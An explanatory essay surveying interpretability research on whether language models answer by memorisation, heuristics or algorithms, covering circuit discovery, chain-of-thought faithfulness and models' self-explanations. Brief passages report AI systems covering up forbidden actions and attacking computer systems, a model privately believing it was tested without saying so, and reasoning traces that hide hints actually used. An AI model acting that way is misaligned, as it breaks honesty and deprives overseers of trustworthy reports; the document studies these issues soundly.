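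*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a 2025 reproduction, summarises the main findings it re-examined: attention matters more than the MLPs, and a few heads largely determine the outcome. These heads attend to the statement in the prompt whichever answer they support, and they act mostly by raising or lowering the score of the copied answer.

Other research makes it doubtful that each head has a fixed role. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions isn't always the sum of their separate effects. The invented example at the start of this section is too simple because it keeps the algorithm's contribution at 3.0 whatever else changes.

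How firmly a model has stored a fact also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when stored knowledge and the prompt compete directly, a Llama model followed the prompt in 85% of cases for the least certain facts and 54% for the most certain. All five models in the study showed the same trend. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models to choose between the two sources, then found a single direction in one layer that can be adjusted to make them rely more or less on the prompt.

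### Running out of layers

A transformer goes through its layers once for each token it produces, so a computation with several steps may not finish before the last layer. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University studied this with questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The model first has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother.

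The models could usually identify the singer, but they tended to fail when they did so too late for the second step. Suppose the layers that recall people's relatives come a third of the way through a model, and the model identifies Stevie Wonder only halfway through. By then, the layers that could have supplied the answer have already run, and the model can't go back to them before it produces the next token.

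More layers improve the chances of success, but less than one might expect. Geva's group found that larger models tend to use the first half of their layers to extract a single fact, however many layers they have. Geva's explanation is that nothing in training pushes them to use fewer.

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more passes through its layers. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on valid syllogisms with false conclusions rose from 61% to 93%. The original errors looked like interference, but extra computation corrected most of them. The same mistake can therefore fit two of the four categories.

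### What right and wrong answers show

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant competence. GPT-2 XL never produced four closing parentheses when it should have, but it needed only a stronger contribution from ten of its attention heads. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the remedy for a failure depends on its cause. A missing mechanism requires more pretraining, while training after pretraining may be enough if the mechanism is inactive, misapplied or outweighed. A model that runs out of computation needs more room to reason.

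More elaborate tests of behaviour have the same limitation. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. They ran a similar test on GPT-4 with seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike, which they took as evidence that it had no coherent model of the puzzle. But when Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of taxi routes, the route model internally represented the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which it failed the test. GPT-4's low score could therefore mean either that it lacked a coherent model of the puzzle or that it had one and applied it unreliably.

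A right answer also doesn't show that a sound mechanism determined it. If all three mechanisms in the invented example favoured B, the probability of B would be 99.8%, and it would still be 97% without the algorithm. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a similar case, in which researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model was reliable, but it based its classifications partly on which actors the reviews named. Replacing an actor's name with one that the training data associated with the opposite verdict often flipped the classification.

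Questions on which the mechanisms favour different answers are more informative about which one a model uses than questions on which they agree. Qwen2.5-32B's perfect score on valid arguments with true conclusions is weak evidence that it follows logic, because a model that judged only whether the conclusion was true would also score 100%. On valid arguments with false conclusions, such a model would score 0%, so Qwen's 61% is better evidence that it responds to logical form, even though the score is lower.

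## How can researchers tell which mechanism produced an answer?

Researchers can test a model on questions where its mechanisms would give different answers, and they can often make such questions by altering existing ones. If they change 24 + 38 to 24 + 39, a model that recalls the nearest stored sum will answer 62, while one that adds will answer 63. They can also change how a question looks without changing its answer, for example by writing "twenty-four plus thirty-eight". A model that adds should still answer 62, but the words may not activate a sum that the model has stored as digits.

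A heuristic can pass or fail either test, depending on whether the change affects what it responds to. For example, changing 38 to 39 would affect a rule about last digits but barely alter a rough estimate of the sum's size.

### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, so that the questions looked much the same but meant something different. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday.

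Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every question ten times without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the lookalikes. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to lookalikes, they treated the question as a trick question. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern and got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the lookalikes right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on the lookalikes, but it had the smallest drop and answered the large majority of them literally. Every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers to the lookalikes.

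The researchers tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. This is the study's best evidence that memorisation caused some of the errors, because a general weakness at literal questions would not depend on how well the model had memorised the original.

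However, the main scores don't separate memorised answers from heuristics. A model that says the horse is called Sunday is probably repeating the stored answer, while one that invents a new trick is more likely following a rule of thumb that questions like this involve a trick. Fascendini and colleagues counted both kinds of answer as "inventive" reasoning.

That rule of thumb is also quite sensible. Questions that look like riddles nearly always are riddles, and asking how an ordinary event is possible suggests there is something to explain. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. Their comparison with people is fairer for the lookalikes than for the real riddles, because they excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably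 seen most of the riddles in training.

### Familiar reasoning with invented names

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, did the reverse by changing the familiar content while keeping the reasoning the same. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text, with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version consistent, so if the original reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

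All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for a small Olmo 3 model on questions that required inference but not arithmetic or dates.

Tighidet and colleagues found that the models' wrong answers about the fictitious texts were rarely the real-world answers. If the models were skipping the reasoning and recalling stored facts, they should often have given those answers. The researchers therefore concluded that direct recall is not the main way memory affects these models' reasoning.

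The drop was not specific to reasoning either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, lost 7.0 points on both the reasoning questions and the questions whose answers were stated in the text. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from reading unfamiliar names and numbers.

The test for recall can also miss a model that recalls answers to the original questions, because a fictitious text no longer mentions Apollo and so contains little that would activate stored facts about Apollo. The riddle lookalikes kept most of the original words, and models did seem to give stored answers to them. The two studies are compatible if a stored answer affects the output only when the input resembles the one the model learned it from.

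### What tests from outside can't settle

Altering a question can change which mechanisms become active. If a model answers correctly about a real space programme but fails on an invented one, researchers can't tell from the failure whether it reasoned properly about the real programme or recalled the answer.

Good performance on altered questions is also ambiguous, because enough heuristics can cover every case in the test. Claude's method of combining a rough estimate with a last digit would pass both tests on 24 + 38. Poor performance could come from any of the four kinds of failure in the previous section. Queloz and Beckmann capture part of this problem by distinguishing the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold* on the output. A mix of right and wrong answers can come from a crude method that always controls the output or from an excellent one that only sometimes does.

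They give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. She can't tell from the model's 95% score on a diagnosis benchmark whether to trust this answer. She could check how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she is asking the model to find.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's researchers studied a diagnosis of this kind inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same tracing method as for 36 + 59. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's answer was visual disturbances. It could have produced this answer because medical texts often mention visual disturbances near the other details in the prompt, or because it had identified preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy,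 and recalled another of its symptoms.

The researchers found that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for further symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's answer changed to asking about decreased appetite, which fits Claude's other candidate diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. This is good evidence that the original answer depended on the preeclampsia diagnosis.

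A model may use more than one mechanism to answer a single prompt. One model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by two routes. The first goes from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, while the second goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Both raise the score of "Austin".

### How circuit discovery works

A trace covers only one prompt. To find out how a model handles a whole task, researchers search for a circuit, and in recent years they have automated the search. They treat the model as a network, with a connection wherever a component can read what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 of these connections. A typical search has four steps.

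1. The researchers collect prompts for the task, such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to".
2. They prepare altered prompts that lack the information needed for the answer.
3. A program removes connections that hardly affect the output. One widely used method, ACDC, tries them one at a time. It replaces what each connection carries with the value from the altered prompt, and discards the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold.
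4. The researchers run the model with only the remaining connections intact and check that it still does the task.

A common measure for the last step is *faithfulness*:

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. $G$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection ablated. If "Mary" is right, "John" is wrong, and $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 3.2 for the circuit and 0 with every connection ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. Researchers often look for the smallest circuit with about this faithfulness.

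This procedure can return different circuits for the same task. Suppose ten attention heads each add 1 to Mary's lead, and a circuit passes if it gives her a lead of at least 4. Any four heads are enough, so there are 210 possible four-head circuits, and some pairs of them share no heads. The model itself uses all ten heads every time. A search that removes heads one by one will usually keep the ones it tries last, because by then removing another would bring the lead below 4.

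ACDC's results show this dependence on order. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which ACDC tried the attention heads within each layer, which should make no difference. The resulting circuits for the John-and-Mary task used 608 different connections in total, but only 174 appeared in every circuit. With another search method, changing only the names in the prompts led to different circuits.

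### Backup components

Ablation can also change which mechanism produces the answer. When researchers ablated GPT-2 Small's name-copying heads in the John-and-Mary task, other heads that had contributed little took over some of the copying. Researchers call this compensation the *hydra effect*.

### Twenty searches for the same circuit

Chen and colleagues argue that several sufficient circuits are active in normal use, not just held as backups. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the John-and-Mary task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always preferred the right name, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits. On eight other tests, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

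Twenty searches for the John-and-Mary task produced circuits that used 7,382 different connections in total, of which only 11 appeared in all twenty circuits. That small overlap exaggerates how much the circuits differ, because even a connection that every search had an 80% chance of keeping would appear in all twenty only about 1% of the time.

With only the 11 shared connections, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them it was right 86.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues stress that none of the three is indispensable, since the full model's accuracy stayed at about 99.9% after they removed any one. But removing any two cut it to about 31%.

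When the researchers removed all three from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing between two names. When they searched again without the three, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. These searches succeeded only after they split the task in two by the order in which the names appeared. GPT-2 therefore seems to have a small shared core for the whole task, even though most of each circuit is replaceable.

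It is also unclear how independent the circuits are. Without the first circuit's connections, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the network, when switched on, interferes with the second circuit. A circuit that works in isolation may not control the answer in the full model.

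The circuits vary partly because the test was lenient, requiring only that they score the right name above the wrong one. Under a similar requirement, another search method found pairs of circuits that overlapped by as little as 6%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, which is still far from a unique circuit. Chen and colleagues suggest that this stricter requirement keeps connections that have little to do with the task. It also rules out circuits that get the right answer in a way that doesn't match the rest of the model's behaviour.

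### Different mechanisms or different samples of one?

If two searches find different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of the same one. Two studies from 2026 used different tasks and reached opposite conclusions.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit that handled both. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the two tasks depend on largely different computations. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of the circuits found for each task separately.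 High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

They then made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the John-and-Mary sentence or changing which box the question was about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it also worked on others, in up to three models per task:

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
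|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

When one circuit works on another's questions but not the reverse, it may include the other circuit's mechanism. The seven pairs in which neither circuit works on the other's questions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Some one-way failures were also large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

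In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, later sees its beginning again, and has to predict the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked quite different for common and rare words, and those for rare words were systematically larger.

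But circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by circuits for most frequency levels were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between runs on common and rare words also didn't disrupt the copying. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent division of labour "phantom specialization" and conclude that the searches sampled different parts of one mechanism.

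A method that can't detect separate mechanisms would have given the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on small transformers that they had trained to follow two rules. With one cue, the network had to copy from the prompt, and with another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference. It could still miss specialisation in how a component handles different positions in the text, or in individual features within a component.

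The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a difference in layout does not establish a difference in mechanism, and they recommend testing each circuit under the other conditions. Rai and colleagues ran that kind of test, and some of their circuits failed. The studies also agree on the one kind of task they share, continuing a repeated sequence, where all nine pairs worked in both directions. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first may change the computation a task requires, while making a word rarer does not.

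Some of the 93 failures in one or both directions may still be due to chance in the search. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in their test questions, but not for variation between repeated searches on the same variant. Searching several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, would help. The large drop between the first and eighth objects is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since circuits transferred less well the further apart the positions were.

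How researchers run a circuit also affects their conclusions. Many studies keep all of each circuit component's outgoing connections, instead of only those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and that it hid differences between circuits.

### Two faulty inferences

Queloz and Beckmann describe two mistakes that are easy to make with this kind of evidence. In one, which they call the *localisation fallacy*, researchers find a sound circuit for a task, see that it is inactive in some cases, and conclude that the model has no sound method for those cases. This follows only if the model has no other sound circuit for the task.

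An inactive circuit is weaker evidence of a problem if the model can do the same task another way. For example, if Llama-3.1-8B's 28 addition neurons were inactive on five-digit numbers, Llama might still add those numbers properly by other means, in which case a monitor that watched only these neurons would raise a false alarm. But their inactivity would be some evidence of a problem, because the ablation results show that Llama has no good substitute for them on ordinary sums.

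The other mistake, the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, is to conclude that no sound procedure produced an answer because the answer depends partly on a heuristic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, it makes a rough estimate, but the estimate is only one part of a method that gives the exact sum. The same inference is often reasonable with people. A teacher can infer that a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less" doesn't understand the problems.

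Researchers can make the opposite mistake by calling a set of heuristics a sound procedure because it gives the right answer, without checking where it fails. Claude's method fails when the estimate is too far off, so researchers also need to know how often that happens across the relevant range of numbers.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Explaining models completely has proved difficult. Over the past year, the team has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

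Lindsey also cites urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Some AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to those decisions. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

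*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes that the older programme has stalled, arguing that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata thinks an early image model misled the field because design flaws made its later layers look like arbitrary mixtures. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% after ordinary design improvements. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers will find it easier to say what each component responds to, but will still have to work out which components determined a particular answer. Nikankin and colleagues' study of arithmetic neurons left a similar gap.

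Anthropic's team now makes more use of tools that translate internal values into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It trains one copy of a model to describe a set of internal values in words and another copy to reconstruct the values from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Like a probe, such a description doesn't show that the model used the information to produce its answer. The training also rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

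## Does writing out its reasoning make a model follow one procedure?

Suppose a model writes 6,302, the answer to 2,417 + 3,885, one digit at a time. The second digit, 3, depends on a carry that starts in the last column, so the model has to work through three columns inside its layers before writing it. If the model first writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, it can start with "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1", then "1 + 8 + 1 = 10, carry 1", and each line requires only a small sum.

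Writing out its reasoning helps a model follow one procedure because each token it writes becomes input to its next pass. If the model runs out of layers partway through a computation, it can write down the result so far and continue from the first layer in the next pass. In theory, a transformer with unlimited precision and unlimited room to write could carry out any procedure that a computer can. Writing also corrects small errors, as Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. When the model is adding numbers, for example, if the internal signal for a carry is slightly too weak, the model still writes "1", and the next step starts from an exact value.

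Writing out its reasoning therefore allows a model to follow one long procedure, but doesn't force it to. The same mixture of memorised answers, heuristics and algorithms still produces every line. The original question also stays in the input, so a mechanism that ignores the written reasoning can still add to an answer's score.

### Three influences on one cipher

GPT-4's uneven performance on ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet suggested both memorisation and step-by-step work. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested how much written reasoning helped GPT-4 and two other models decode seven-letter strings. For most shift sizes, GPT-4 got every string wrong when it had to answer directly, but it averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote out its work one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent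 puzzle that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the reasoning the task required.

If the model moves along the alphabet step by step and sometimes makes mistakes, shifts that take more steps should be harder. A shift of 25 is the same as one step the other way, so a shift of $n$ needs only $\min(n, 26-n)$ steps per letter. If each step is right 99% of the time, a seven-letter string would come out right 93% of the time at a shift of 1 or 25, but 43% at a shift of 12. GPT-4's accuracy followed this pattern, falling and then recovering as the shift grew. Not all its errors were random, because it sometimes seemed to move the right number of places in the wrong direction.

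A shift of 13 needs the most steps of all, yet accuracy jumped there, which again points to memorisation of this common shift. (Internet forums use it to hide spoilers.)

GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of strings that stood for common words such as "mariner", but 26% of those that stood for nonsense such as "xcbrouw". A model may work out the letters S, T, A and Z and still write the more probable "STAY".

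Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters in GPT-4's working with its final answers, for 100 strings of each kind:

| Answer | Shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common word | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
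| Nonsense | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 got 70 common words right at a shift of 13, and its working contained a mistake in 55 of those cases. Some of these are probably good guesses, since a familiar word is easy to recognise from nearly correct letters. GPT-4 could not have guessed a nonsense string like "xcbrouw" that way, so the nonsense strings are better evidence of memorisation. It still got 19 of them right after faulty working at a shift of 13, but only one at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13, the common shift, the model could reach the answer either through the letters it had written or directly from the coded string.

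The written letters still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its performance dropped to about what it had been without written reasoning.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025, companies were training *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely publicised paper from Apple, tested them on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, or 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

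The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on large ones. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues saw such results as signs of a possible fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

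Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, and the versions with six or more pairs were impossible with the boat provided. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short, and found that several could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. But the trial was small, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, yet most failed before nine.

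*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a replication, supported each side on a different puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across the river when the puzzle was solvable, but it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation that needs no failure of reasoning. They gave three reasoning models a simple rule for choosing each move and shuffled the disks' labels, so that a memorised solution would not fit. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They attribute this to small errors in attention that build up over a long text until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, the chance of completing $c$ steps without a mistake is:

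$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Here $r$ is a noise rate. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 4% at 500. A model can therefore seem unable to do a task beyond a certain length, even though it follows the same procedure with the same noise throughout. The full formula has two parameters that the researchers fit to each model and task, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for their explanation. But the formula fit nearly all their results, from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks.

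The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they wrote a prompt that set out a digit-by-digit method and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted. If they are right, the model switched between procedures even though it could write out its reasoning, and kept to one only when the prompt imposed it.

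Length alone no longer prevents AI systems from solving these puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that newer models can go further mainly because they have learned from more examples, and that most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm.

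### What a checked proof shows

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

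This result is strong evidence that language models can contribute to long, exact arguments. But the checks apply only to the finished proof, not to how it was found. Claude might have reached a given step by recalling a published technique, by following a rule of thumb about what usually works, or by going through the cases one by one, and Lean would accept the step in each case. The finished text doesn't show which process Claude used either, since Rubinstein also confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines.

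People can also be sure that a proof is right well before they can follow it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

In mathematics, how a model reached its answer matters less when a checker can verify the result. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems, including in fields where results are harder to verify.

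### Answers that don't depend on the working

One way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to cut that reasoning short. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this at different points with three models based on DeepSeek-R1 and asked for the answer immediately. On school maths problems in English and some other widely used languages, the models were right about 20% of the time before they had written any reasoning.

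The researchers also scored how often the models were right before the answer had appeared in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model scored 0.53 on school problems in English but only 0.06 on competition problems. So the model could often answer the easier problems without finishing its working, but rarely the harder ones.

An early answer might be memorised, because these school problems have been public for years. Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved without reasoning and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the changed problems without reasoning and 20% with it. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model got 81% right without reasoning and 99% with it. The researchers conclude that the models memorise some answers but mostly work them out internally.

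The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The 32% is an upper limit on memorisation, since about a tenth of the altered problems kept their old answers. But the test recorded only whether the model repeated the old answer, not whether it found the new one, so the other 68% could include many wrong answers.

Written reasoning can also improve answers when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions with reasoning switched on or off. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but succeeded after listing the kings in order. The researchers took the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The facts acted as reminders that made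 a stored answer easier to retrieve.

Even meaningless text helped when it replaced the reasoning. With "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for the model's ordinary reasoning. The gap between filler and ordinary reasoning was wider when the model had many attempts at each question. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. It can't extend a chain of dependent steps as real working does, because text fixed in advance carries no result back to the first layer. GPT-4 gained nothing from its asterisks, perhaps because it was not trained to reason at length or because decoding depends on the letters themselves.

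False facts in a model's reasoning can also mislead it. When all the facts in Gemini's reasoning were correct, 41.4% of its final answers to those questions were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Part of this gap probably arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different attempts at the same question.

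In other cases, the written reasoning leaves out what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples. In one, the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but a trace of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value. In other examples, models miscalculate a length in one line and use the correct length in a later one without mentioning the change. In tests where a hint was planted in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem.

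### Text that carries the computation and text that accompanies it

A chain of thought is part of the computation if the model needs the written text to reach its answer. But a model can also write out reasoning for an answer it would have reached anyway. That reasoning can look just as sensible, so reading a chain of thought isn't enough to tell whether the model needed it.

We can test this by changing a written step and letting the model continue. Suppose we replace "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" with "7 + 5 = 12, carry 0" in the working for 2,417 + 3,885. A model that computes from its text should now answer 6,292. If it still answers 6,302, it either has another way to get the answer or has corrected the mistake. Altering a step is more informative than deleting it, because we can predict a particular wrong answer instead of just worse performance.

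If changing or removing a reasoning step doesn't alter the answer, the model may still have used that step. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30 to 60% of the reasoning steps in open models had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. Some of those steps may be unused, but others may repeat information that the model could get elsewhere in its text, just as one attention head can compensate when another is ablated.

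A changed answer can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write itself, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. Random edits of the same size would help separate these explanations. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking whether the model's internal values that go with a written step affect what follows. The state-tracking experiment by Shih and colleagues supports this advice, since the model usually followed its edited internal record instead of the state written in the text.

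Whether a model relies on the steps it writes also depends on the problem. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and recommend judging this task by task. A model may need every written step to add two 30-digit numbers but none to add 24 and 38, even if it lays out both sums the same way. A remark such as "this looks like a test" also needs checking before anyone assumes it affects what the model does next.

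## Does a model's account of itself describe the mechanism that acts?

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the model had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. The researchers traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same features, so the wording had not made Claude switch to carrying.

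Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a possible explanation. Claude may have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do addition without that guidance. People write about carrying, so describing it lowers a model's loss on their text, whether or not the model adds that way.

Claude could in principle draw on its earlier computation when explaining its answer, because attention heads can fetch values from the position where the model worked out 95. But the model would also need a mechanism that turns those values into an accurate description. Such a mechanism would do little to help it predict ordinary text during training, because the people who wrote that text don't add the way Claude does.

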